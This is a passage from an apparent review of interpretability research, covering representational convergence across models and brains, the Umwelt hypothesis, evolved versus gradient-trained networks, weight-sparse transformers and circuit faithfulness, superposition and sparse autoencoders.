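When they compared fixed layers instead, either in the middle of the models or at the end, calibration did not reverse the trend in any family. Global convergence is therefore still possible, but these results do not establish it. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families had only three sizes each, so a trend could easily arise by chance. The results also depended on limiting extreme activations before scaling them, as Huh and colleagues had done. Without this step, the BLOOMZ trend at the middle layers went from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA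 and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap, which is a problem for the Aristotelian hypothesis as well as the Platonic one.

A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88% of those shared by vision and language models, so the trees added less information than they seemed to. In the six-word example, all the shared links are of this kind. The models also shared more of the other links than chance would predict, but this overlap showed no clear trend with model size.

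Shi and colleagues reply that the overlap Koepke and colleagues reported fell because ten neighbours among millions of items is a much finer test than ten among a thousand. This explains the fall, but Koepke and colleagues made the test finer on purpose, and other models can pass it. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, each doubling of the collection reduced the overlap between vision and language models by about a third, between pairs of vision models by about 14%, and between language models that differed only in their random starting point by about 1%.

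Even two runs of the same training process can produce different internal representations. Shi and colleagues trained simple networks, which compute only weighted sums, to compress and reconstruct data. Such networks can produce the same output from many different internal representations. Without any pressure towards small weights, none of 500 pairs of runs met the researchers' standards for matching neighbours, distances or CKA (a measure of similarity between representations), even in the limit of infinite data. With weight decay, a common technique that penalises large weights, the runs agreed reliably once they had about 4,000 training examples. In this case, convergence depended on the preference for simple solutions that weight decay introduced.

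### Translation without a dictionary

A similarity score may be hard to interpret, but researchers can also test whether the similarity is useful. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang et al., 2025) does this with text embeddings, which are lists of several hundred numbers that represent passages of text. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists, which makes embeddings useful for search. But lists from different models are usually incompatible, even for the same passage.

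Jha and colleagues built vec2vec, a program that translates embeddings from one model to another. They trained it on a million embeddings from each model, with no passage appearing in both sets. The program converts each embedding into a common intermediate form and then into the target model's form. It learns to make its translations indistinguishable from real embeddings, to recover the original embedding after translating it there and back, and to preserve the relationships between passages.

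In tests on new passages, in groups of 8,192, vec2vec translated from a model called GTR to one with a different architecture, called Granite. The result was closest to the correct passage 99% of the time. Without translation, the matches were no better than chance.

This is good evidence that these models share structure, because vec2vec had no matching examples to learn from and could rely only on how each model arranges its embeddings. Some of the other results are less impressive, because several of the models are based on the same earlier model, BERT, and for two of them even the untranslated embeddings matched perfectly. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts.

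The translations worked less well on some unfamiliar kinds of text. Translations from Granite to another model, GTE, were 95% accurate for tweets and for search queries and encyclopedia passages like those in training, but only 8% accurate for medical records. Jha and colleagues also limit their claim to models trained on the same kind of data with the same training goal. Koepke and colleagues note that attempts to match images to text without paired examples have worked only in restricted settings, such as collections with a hundred categories.

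### The same internet

All of these models learned from text and photographs that people made and chose to put online, and their training data often overlaps. Koepke and colleagues think the broad agreement between vision and language models is to be expected from overlapping internet data. The models may therefore have learned the same human habits, such as writing numbers in base 10, rather than the structure of the world.

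The choice of test data can also affect the results. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a representation depends on both the model and its inputs, so the models alone are unlikely to explain all the agreement.

In reply, the argument about many tasks suggests that agreement between models should increase as their training data becomes broader. A peculiarity of one dataset affects only the models trained on it. As the data grows to include more of the internet and more scientific measurements, models have to account for more of the world, and Huh and colleagues expect that fewer representations can do this.

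But the shared-data objection predicts the same increase. Developers often broaden their data by collecting more of the same internet, so the training data of different models overlaps more. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need models whose data became broader without overlapping more.

Huh and colleagues estimated how similar colours are from how often they appear near each other in photographs, and separately from language models trained on text. Both methods produced roughly the same arrangement as human colour perception. The pixels in a photograph do not depend on anyone's vocabulary, so the match suggests that text contains real information about the visual world. The match is weaker evidence about minds unlike ours, because people named the colours after seeing them.

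World models, which are networks that learn to predict how an environment will change, do not need human descriptions. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports some convergence among them, though the architecture limited it. These networks learned about the same environment, so the result does not show whether they would converge after different experiences.

Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers often try to build systems that reason as people do, and favour designs that run well on existing hardware. AI systems could therefore become more alike even if very different kinds of intelligence are possible. The Platonic hypothesis covers only systems that are good at many tasks. A program that only predicts protein structures might rely on shortcuts that are useless for other tasks.

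### Why shared structure may still be unreadable

Neighbour overlap and CKA show whether two models treat the same items as similar, but not why. Two models might both place a poem next to a legal contract because of a property no person has noticed, and the score would be just as high as if the reason were obvious.

The scores also don't reflect some differences that matter to a person trying to read a network. Suppose one neuron in a network is 1 for French text and another is 1 for questions, and each is otherwise 0. A French statement is then (1, 0), an English question is (0, 1) and a French question is (1, 1). Rotating these points by 45 degrees gives a second network, with the values (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1.41). The distances between the points stay the same, so neighbour overlap and CKA both give a perfect score of 1. But in the second network, the first neuron is 0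 for a French question, and the second neuron responds to both French and questions. Someone examining the neurons one at a time would find this network harder to understand than the first.

Translation has the same limitation. With vec2vec, a researcher can convert embeddings from one model into those of another without knowing what the numbers mean in either. The translation may help people interpret one model if they already understand the other, but it won't help if they understand neither.

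Olah and colleagues found that high-low frequency detectors recur across networks and that people can understand what they do, but each finding needed its own evidence. They showed that the feature recurs by looking for it in other networks, and they worked out what it does by studying the images that activate it and the weights that produce it.

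## Comparing artificial networks with brains

Two AI models may resemble each other because they learned from the same internet data. A match between a network and a brain is harder to explain this way. A large language model trains on roughly ten trillion words, while a person hears or reads about 100 million, according to *Toward a Science of Intelligence* (Ganguli, 2026). A monkey reads none, so if its brain and a network still represent images in similar ways, that is better evidence that very different systems converge on the same representations than agreement between two models would be.

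### Predicting a brain from a network

Researchers show the same pictures to a network and to a person or animal. With people, they usually use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. With monkeys, they can record neurons through electrodes. They then look for a formula that predicts the response of each voxel or neuron from the network's activations:

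predicted response = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here the a's are activations, and the researchers choose the w's and b to fit the recordings. A formula with thousands of adjustable numbers can fit almost anything, so the researchers fit it on some of the pictures and test it on the others. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual responses.

Brain recordings are noisy, which limits how high the score can be. If noise limits the correlation to 0.8, a score of 0.6 is corrected to 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) applies this kind of correction to human fMRI and macaque neurons. Models can also be compared with how well one animal's brain predicts another's. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) reports that models of the mouse visual cortex reach nearly 90% of that level, but that models fall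 short on some other datasets.

### Shared dimensions in vision

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, asked whether the structure that many networks share is also the structure they share with people. They divided each network's activations into dimensions, which are independent directions along which the activations vary from picture to picture. Each dimension d received two scores:

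universality(d) = median of r(d, network 1), …, r(d, network m)
brain similarity(d) = mean of r(d, person 1), …, r(d, person 8)

The value r(d, network 1) measures how well network 1's activations predict dimension d on new pictures, and r(d, person 1) measures how well one person's fMRI responses predict it. All eight people saw the same 872 photographs.

The study covered 20 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, 19 with different architectures, and 9 trained on different tasks, such as classifying objects or solving jigsaw puzzles. Most of their nearly 230,000 dimensions scored close to zero on both measures, while a small minority scored high on both. Hardly any dimensions matched the brain well but appeared in only a few networks.

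The correlation between universality and brain similarity was 0.61, 0.65 and 0.68 in the three groups. Part of this correlation arises because the dimensions along which activations vary most tend to be the most universal. When Chen and Bonner controlled for this, the correlations fell to 0.29, 0.40 and 0.32. Untrained networks also shared dimensions, but these matched the brain much less well, so the match depends on learning.

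Chen and Bonner then reduced each trained network to its five most universal dimensions. This hardly lowered any network's overall similarity to the visual cortex, and on average raised it slightly. However, Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2025), in *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, found that the cortex spreads information about a scene over thousands of dimensions, and that methods limited to the strongest ones miss most of it. A network can therefore get a good similarity score even if it fails to match most of what the cortex represents.

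A post on the LessWrong forum, also titled *universal dimensions of visual representation*, called the study "among the strongest evidence yet" for the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that many kinds of mind will arrive at the same concepts. The study is good evidence that some of the structure networks share comes from more than the habits of AI developers. But whether a dimension counts as universal depends on which networks researchers compare. Chen and Bonner point out that networks trained to count red pixels would all share a dimension for red pixels, which would be of little use for other tasks.

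### Are the shared dimensions readable?

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can make sense of shared dimensions. They recorded how each of 162 vision models arranged 22,248 photographs of objects, and summarised each arrangement with 50 dimensions. For 1,059 of these dimensions, online raters judged whether the 64 photographs with the highest values shared an object or concept, a visual appearance, both or neither.

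Raters found no pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions, but in only 4% of the most universal ones. Models with more universal dimensions were better at predicting the activity of neurons in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, an area important for recognising objects (a correlation of 0.74). When people had to pick the odd one out of three objects, the more universal half of a model's dimensions predicted their choice 42% of the time and the other half 37%, compared with 33% by chance.

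In these models, the universal dimensions are also easier to interpret, as the convergence reading would predict. However, the model-specific dimensions contributed about as much to how each model arranged the photographs, so someone who understood only the universal dimensions would miss much of what each model represents.

The dimensions that puzzled the raters may not be alien. Raters saw only a set of pictures, with no explanation or training. The method also cannot separate features stored in superposition, so a dimension that looks meaningless could be a mixture of several readable features. Convergence was incomplete even for the most universal dimension, which scored 0.54 out of 1, while independent runs of the same model typically reached 0.84.

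### More accurate, less like a brain

If capable systems converge on one way of seeing, networks should resemble brains more closely as they improve, and for several years they did. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) report in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that this trend reversed once networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of classifying photographs. At that point, the best-matching network explained about half of the variation in the responses of monkey neurons, and more accurate networks explained less. EVA-02, a 2023 network that beat people on one version of the test, matched the monkeys' brains about as well as a small network from 2019.

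Linsley and colleagues also asked people to mark the parts of a picture that mattered for recognising the object, and compared these with the parts that most affected each network's answer. The most accurate networks relied more on things people ignore, such as backgrounds and watermarks. When the researchers trained networks to use the same parts of the picture as people, the match with monkey neurons improved.

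This is evidence that better performance alone does not make a network brain-like. The result may reflect ImageNet more than vision in general, since a watermark helps with classifying internet photographs but not with catching a ball. The trend is also different for language. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* that larger models align better with the brain's responses to natural language.

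### Good predictions, different mechanisms

All these studies rely on prediction or on similarity scores. In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) argue that neither can show that a network and a brain work in the same way. For example, a digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock, although it has no gears.

Ordinary photographs make it hard to tell recognition mechanisms apart because shape, texture and colour usually go together. A network that recognises elephants by their skin texture may predict the responses of a brain that recognises them by their outline. The difference shows in a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture, which people call a cat and many networks label an elephant.

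Bowers and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which Marin Dujmović and colleagues added small patches of pixels to photographs so that the position of the patch gave away the category. A network trained on these pictures learned to use the patches. The researchers then chose the positions so that categories that produced similar responses in a macaque's brain had patches close together. The network's similarity to the macaque brain rose to about the level of networks trained on normal photographs, although it was only locating patches.

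The patches were contrived, but texture and shape go together in almost any collection of photographs. Bowers and colleagues therefore want researchers to change one property of the pictures at a time and check whether the network and the brain react alike. In a published commentary, the neuroscientist Martin Schrimpf and his co-authors objected that Bowers and colleagues dispute the leading models of human vision without producing alternatives. That is a reasonable complaint about how to choose between models, but it doesn't resolve the question of mechanisms, because the best available predictor may still work differently from the brain.

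A simulated fish provides a cleaner test, because its designers know exactly how its circuit works. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) used a virtual zebrafish larva that responds to moving stripes. They had a language model write and repeatedly revise programs to predict the activity of 36 units in the larva's brain. The best program was more accurate than established forecasting methods when the stripes moved in familiar ways. But programs written without a diagram of which units were connected failed on a new kind of motion, and the connections they implied did not match those in the simulated circuit. When the researchers supplied the diagram, the model wrote a program that also worked for the new motion. This program recovered which connections excite or inhibit, and roughly how strongly.

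More detailed comparisons can expose mismatches that a single score hides. In *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026) used fMRI recordings of eight people who saw the same 515 pictures several times. They identified response patterns that reliably recurred when a person saw a picture again, then tested which of these patterns they could predict from other people's brains and from artificial networks. Other people's brains recovered 96% of the most reliable pattern and 87% of the top ten. In some cases, a trained network and an untrained one predicted the brain about equally well overall but recovered different patterns.

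Given these results, the findings about universal dimensions still show that networks and brains make some of the same information easy to extract, but not that both compute it by the same algorithm.

### The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis

Even where networks and brains represent the same things, they may not be converging on a single best description of the world. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation. An animal's *Umwelt* is the world as the animal perceives it, which depends on its senses and on what matters to it. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people can't, but they don't see red.

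On this hypothesis, a system's representations depend on its environment, senses, body, goals and resources. For a network, the equivalents include its training data, architecture and training task. Two systems' representations align to the extent that these constraints overlap. Bosch and colleagues argue that existing studies cover a narrow range of constraints. Vision networks usually learn from photographs people took of places where people live, and often sort them into categories people named. The networks' resemblance to human brains may show only that both belong to the same cluster of systems with similar constraints.

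The Umwelt hypothesis differs from universality mainly in what it predicts about differences between systems' representations. If there is one best representation, as universality holds, these differences are errors that more data and capacity should remove. The Umwelt hypothesis predicts that many of them are systematic and useful, and that systems form several clusters. Bosch and colleagues expect that a bee with a larger brain and more data would still not acquire human representations. Researchers could test the two views by training networks on echoes or smells. Universality predicts that such networks will approach the same representations as other capable systems, while the Umwelt hypothesis predicts that they will group with animals that face similar constraints.

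Some results fit the Umwelt hypothesis. Among networks with the same architecture and training images, Mahner and colleagues found more universal dimensions in those trained to recognise objects or scenes than in those trained on tasks such as removing noise. A network trained only on faces had a universality score of 0.056, compared with just over 0.10 for similar networks trained on varied objects. *Representations converge as brain maps diverge along the cortical hierarchy* (2026) reports that, in a study of 394 twins, representations were sensitive to the environment in which a person developed.

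Other results fit both hypotheses. Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025), in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, studied people who heard the same story in English, Chinese or French. A formula that predicted one group's brain responses from a language model also predicted the responses of people listening in another language. This could be because meaning has a universal structure, or simply because all the listeners were human and heard the same story.

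Bosch and colleagues also cite differences between species, such as the sixteen types of light receptor in mantis shrimp, compared with three in people. These differences are weak evidence against the Platonic hypothesis, because its proponents accept that systems with different information cannot form identical representations. The Umwelt hypothesis is also hard to test. Bosch and colleagues allow constraints to overlap "on a deeper structural level", so almost any agreement could be attributed to an overlap found afterwards. For a fair test, researchers would have to specify in advance which constraints matter.

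If the hypothesis is right, how easily we can understand a network should depend partly on how much its training data overlaps with human experience. Success at understanding a network trained on photographs of kitchens would then be a poor guide to whether we could understand one trained on protein sequences.

### Resembling something unexplained

Even a perfect match with the human brain would not make a network understandable, because scientists cannot yet explain the brain. Ganguli writes that researchers are only beginning to understand how intelligence arises from about 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Having a visual cortex doesn't help a person describe its algorithms either. Almost everyone can recognise a friend's face, but nobody can write down the steps their brain takes to do it.

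A match can still be a reason to expect people to have concepts for what a network represents, such as animals or food. Explaining how the network arrives at those categories is a separate task, but it may be easier than explaining the brain because researchers can record everything inside a network. Ganguli describes a network that predicts how the retina responds to natural videos and reproduces the results of two decades of experiments. Analysing the network gave researchers new ideas about how the retina works and predictions they could test.

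## Training experiments that change how readable a network is

A network may be hard to read because its task makes that unavoidable or because of how developers trained it. Comparing finished systems cannot show which, but researchers can investigate by using different methods to train two networks for the same task, then examining the internal structure of both.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

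Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, using networks from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and picked the most interesting as parents for the next 15. Each picture was drawn by a small neural network that took a pixel's position and distance from the centre and gave the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. The program mutated the chosen networks and sometimes added neurons and connections. After many generations, visitors had found butterflies, apples and a skull.

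These networks are unusually easy to inspect because one picture shows a network's output for every possible input, and researchers can draw each neuron's activations the same way.

Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then trained a second network with the same layers, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull picture using gradient descent, the usual training method. The two networks' pictures looked identical.

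Left-right symmetry appeared in the evolved network's early layers and persisted, and separate neurons corresponded to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network's neurons showed irregular patches, and left-right symmetry appeared only in the final output.

The difference also appeared when the researchers changed one weight at a time. In the evolved network, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made an eye wink. In the trained network, every weight they changed distorted the skull in a meaningless way.

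Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because separate pieces do what one piece could do, such as drawing the left and right halves of a picture, and entangled because things that should be independent affect each other. For example, changing a person's hair colour in a picture also changes the trees behind them. The opposite is a *unified factored representation*, which handles each regularity once and keeps independent things separate. The fractured entangled representation resembles Freeborn's idea of fractured understanding, but Freeborn compared his network with a formula, while Kumar and colleagues compared theirs with another network that did the same job.

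The trained network might only look disordered because it contains the same features in a rotated form, spread across several neurons. To test this, Kumar and colleagues looked for simpler patterns in combinations of neurons, and changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disordered, and the evolved skull still varied in meaningful ways.

### What one picture can show

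The skull experiment shows that a readable and an unreadable network can behave the same way. It is much weaker evidence about how networks learn larger tasks. A network that draws one picture only has to get each pixel right, so it gains nothing from using the same computation for both halves. Reuse might help if it had to draw thousands of skulls. Kumar and colleagues suggest this experiment and accept that more examples could unify the representation, but they think more examples might also increase the disorder while reducing errors.

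Much of the evolved network's order also comes from people. Picbreeder's visitors discovered symmetry long before the skull picture appeared, and later pictures inherited it. People like symmetrical pictures, so human taste probably helped select networks that humans find readable. An earlier experiment supports this explanation: when researchers gave the same kind of evolutionary program a fixed target picture and no human guidance, it produced networks with more neurons and connections than the originals. Pursuing a fixed goal directly may therefore do more to make networks hard to read than gradient descent itself.

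For language models, Kumar and colleagues rely mostly on odd mistakes as evidence. GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three attempts, but failed all three times with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. That could mean it had separate mechanisms for counting different things. GPT-4 didn't make the mistake, which could mean it had one general mechanism or just more special cases. Nobody can tell which from the answers alone, as the two skulls show.

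Later work found that gradient descent can produce tidier drawing networks. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) repeatedly removed neurons that nearly duplicated others and retrained the rest. One network shrank from 5,477 weights to 343, and its neurons developed clearer, more symmetrical patterns. Three standard ways of removing weights did not have this effect, even when they left the same number of weights. The best number of layers differed from picture to picture.

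Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, instead changed what training rewards. They added a second network, which they call a unified factored organizer, that tries to compress the first network's activations and then reconstruct them. The first network learns to minimise

total loss = picture error + λ × reconstruction error

where λ sets how much the second term counts. For a butterfly of 256 × 256 pixels, one version had to squeeze each neuron's 65,536 activations into two numbers. Random-looking activations lose almost everything in such a squeeze, so the first network does better if its neurons follow simple patterns. In successful runs, more of the neurons were symmetrical, although the network drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. Other runs worked less well, depending on the random starting weights.

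### Patterns in photographs that people cannot see

A network may also be hard to read because its training data contains useful patterns that people do not notice. Andrew Ilyas and his co-authors gave the best-known evidence for this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, which calls these patterns *non-robust features* and traces adversarial examples to them.

Suppose a classifier separates cats, labelled y = +1, from dogs, labelled y = −1, and f(x) is the strength of some pattern in picture x. The pattern is useful if

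average of y × f(x) > 0

and it is robust if the average stays positive even after someone makes the most harmful small change allowed to each picture. A pattern that averages 0.3 for cats and −0.3 for dogs is useful. If an invisible change can shift it by 0.5 in the wrong direction, the average falls to −0.2, so the pattern is not robust.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether classifiers use such patterns by altering photographs very slightly so that an existing classifier gave a chosen wrong answer. They then used that answer as the label, so a photograph that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". The labels look random to a person, yet a new classifier trained on these photographs could recognise ordinary, correctly labelled ones. It must have learned from the slight alterations, because nothing else in the pictures predicted the labels.

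The researchers also built a second collection from which they removed the non-robust features as far as possible. According to *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), ordinary training produced a classifier with real resistance to such alterations only when it used this collection. What a classifier relies on therefore depends partly on developers' choices. But a classifier that ignores non-robust features loses information that helps it predict labels.

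Later researchers have disputed how foreign these patterns are and how much they explain. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* proposes that many of them respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the patterns are as useful as ordinary features. If they were, it argues, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* argues that some altered pictures contain no such features and succeed only by hitting a blind spot in one network.

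The original experiment still shows that classifiers can learn from information people overlook, but it does not show that people could never understand that information.

### Language models made mostly of zeros

Language models are a harder test because they learn many skills at once. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), a team at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every part of the model, which left about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A weight of zero means no connection, so each neuron had only a few connections for researchers to trace.

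The team then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the average penalty to 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. They fixed every activation outside the circuit at its average value. At any level of performance, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

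The circuit for quotation marks had 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detected any opening quotation mark. Another was positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention layer then used the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text.

A circuit for closing Python lists gave Gao and colleagues a better test of their understanding. A list inside another list must end with two brackets. The model estimated how deeply nested a list was by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. Two open brackets in ten symbols give an average of 0.2, but in 100 symbols they give only 0.02. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would leave out the second closing bracket in long lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, so they may use a similar method, although the shared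 mistake does not prove it.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports that each circuit the team studied closely took about a day of work. The model's other computations remained mostly unexplained, and some of its parts still did several jobs. The paper does not guarantee that the approach will extend to more capable systems.

With the model's overall size fixed, removing more weights made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Larger models with the same number of nonzero weights had both smaller circuits and better predictions. But sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Leo Gao's post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* calls this "a terrible cost". Barez and colleagues write that keeping such models readable beyond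 tens of millions of nonzero weights is still difficult.

A sparse model can avoid this drawback if it is used to explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with translators between their activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark where a double one belonged. The same kind of intervention had a weaker effect in a second test, on colons in Python code.

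### Are the small circuits real?

A circuit can be small and easy to read without being what the model uses. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), Jacob Drori repeated OpenAI's experiment with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits in his tests too, though the advantage was less clear on the task of recognising questions.

Drori then searched for a circuit that performs a nonsense task: after a phrase with a man's name, the next word had to be "is", and after a woman's name it had to be "when". The model had no reason to learn this rule, but the search still found a circuit of about 30 parts that followed it more than 95% of the time. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about ten parts. By removing certain parts, the search had created a behaviour that the complete model did not have.

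Another test used sentences with two names, in which the correct pronoun referred to the first. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences that paired a man with a woman. A circuit could get these right by giving the pronoun opposite in gender to the second name. Many of the circuits failed almost completely when both people had the same gender, although the full model gave the right pronoun 81% of the time.

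These results count against the method for extracting circuits more than against sparse training. Drori also switched removed parts off entirely, whereas OpenAI set them to their average values. He suspects that using the averages might have given more faithful circuits. But the circuits would have been larger, with around 100 parts for choosing a pronoun.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided the search for circuits by asking when each individual weight matters. They removed a weight, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for those places. One rule covered words near speech verbs such as "called" and "shouted". To test a rule, they put the weight back only where the rule applied, and then only where it did not:

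score = the smaller of (share of the damage repaired where the rule applies) and (1 − share repaired elsewhere)

If restoring the weight where the rule applies repairs 80% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else repairs 10%, the score is 0.8. A rule had to score at least 0.75 and apply to at most half of the text.

On new text, short rules reliably predicted when a weight matters for 15% of the nonzero weights in one of OpenAI's sparse models and 9.6% in one of Drori's, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparse training therefore made individual weights much easier to describe, but most of them still had no short rule that worked. The rules also don't describe what a weight contributes when it matters.

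### The price of readability

Other kinds of sparsity may have smaller drawbacks. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited the number of active neurons rather than the number of weights. Their small model, trained on children's stories, had 8,192 neurons in each layer but used only eight of them for each word. A language model described what activated each of 100 neurons, then used the description to predict which new passages would activate it. These predictions were right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model and 60.5% for a dense model that predicted the stories equally well. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer to match the dense model's performance.

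Networks at this level of ability can therefore be easier to read than ordinary training makes them. This may not hold for the most capable models. Gao and colleagues doubt that models whose weights are mostly zero will ever be as efficient as dense ones, and consider it infeasible to build a frontier model this way. They also acknowledge that capable models may perform complex tasks "in ways that fundamentally defy simple description". If readable models always need far more computing power, developers will keep building unreadable ones, even if intelligence does not require networks to be unreadable.

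Sheppard and colleagues found a case in which pressure towards regularity helped instead. They trained small transformers to divide numbers modulo 97, a task that leads to grokking, as modular addition does. With weight decay alone, the median run took 98,000 steps to generalise. Adding the best version of their method cut this to 8,000, though each step required extra computation. Without weight decay, however, one version of the method led to generalisation in only one of eight runs. Part of the benefit may come simply from forcing activations through a narrow bottleneck, since a compressing network with fixed random weights sometimes sped up learning too. Even if a second network can compress the activations, a person may not be able to understand them.

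An unreadable network may contain just a jumble of rules of thumb, although Sheppard and colleagues point out that researchers tend to blame their tools or assume the network contains something sophisticated but alien. One way to investigate is to train a readable network to do the same task. If it performs equally well on the same inputs, the ability did not require the unreadable structure. The case for alien structure becomes stronger if every attempt at a readable version loses the same ability, though a better training method could still produce a readable version that has it.

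## What single neurons and features in large models mean

Neurons are the obvious place to start reading a large model that developers did not train to be readable, because each neuron produces a single number that anyone can record and compare with the input text or picture. In 2026 several teams went back to neurons and found them more readable than most of the field had expected. For several years, most researchers had thought neurons were the wrong place to look because so many are polysemantic.

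### Three features in two neurons

One neuron in InceptionV1, the photograph classifier with the curve detectors, responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. If that neuron is active, a researcher can't tell which of the four the model has detected.

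The superposition hypothesis offers an explanation, which is that each feature has its own combination of neurons and the combinations overlap. Suppose two neurons, which can be positive or negative, have to represent three features:

French = (1, 0)
computer code = (−0.5, 0.87)
recipe = (−0.5, −0.87)

On a graph, these are three arrows 120 degrees apart. To read the strength of a feature, the network multiplies each neuron's activation by the feature's number for that neuron, adds the results and treats a negative total as zero. For a French text, the reading for French is 1, and the reading for code is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, which counts as zero.

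| The text contains | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | French reading | Code reading | Recipe reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Code | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A recipe | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A French recipe | 0.5 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The arrangement works perfectly when one feature is present, less well when two are, and fails when all three are, so it is useful only if the features rarely occur together. If each appears independently in 1% of texts, only about 1% of the texts that contain any of them contain more than one.

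Neuron 1 is positive for French and negative for code and recipes, so it looks polysemantic even though the network distinguishes all three. The network could have put any three features in these positions. If superposition is the cause, the things that activate a neuron may have nothing in common, and looking for a shared theme may be a waste of time.

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common situations, each followed by a different word. If the neuron switches on only in the first situation, the model gets that word right and guesses among three words the rest of the time. Its average penalty is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron switches on in the first two situations, the model always guesses between two words, for an average penalty of ln 2, or about 0.69. Training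 therefore favours the neuron with two unrelated meanings, although no features overlap.

### How sparse autoencoders try to undo it

If a network does use superposition, researchers need to recover the original features from the mixture. A sparse autoencoder tries to rewrite a network's activations x as a sum of features:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, such as (1, 0) for French in the example, each f is the strength of that feature in the current input, and b is a constant. The autoencoder has to learn both the directions and a way of calculating the strengths. No one tells it what the features are. Training only reduces

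loss = squared error of the reconstruction + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

where λ sets how heavily to penalise the total strength of the features.

The second term is needed because many different sums give the same activations. In the example, (1, 0) equals French at strength 1. It also equals French at strength 2 plus code and recipe at strength 1 each, since the extra amounts cancel out. Both sums reproduce the activations exactly, but the first has a total strength of 1 and the second a total of 4, so the penalty favours the first, simpler one.

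Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on eight billion sets of activations from a layer of 512 neurons. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, using up to 34 million features. Many of these features were much easier to interpret than neurons.

It is less clear whether the model itself is made of these features. Bricken and colleagues left open whether they are real components or a convenient description added afterwards. An autoencoder never reconstructs the activations exactly, so its features leave out part of the computation. Increasing the number of features can also split one feature into several narrower ones, which makes it hard to say how many there are. Autoencoders have also had disappointing practical results, including worse performance than simple baselines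 on a benchmark that *Methodological disaster zone* cites.

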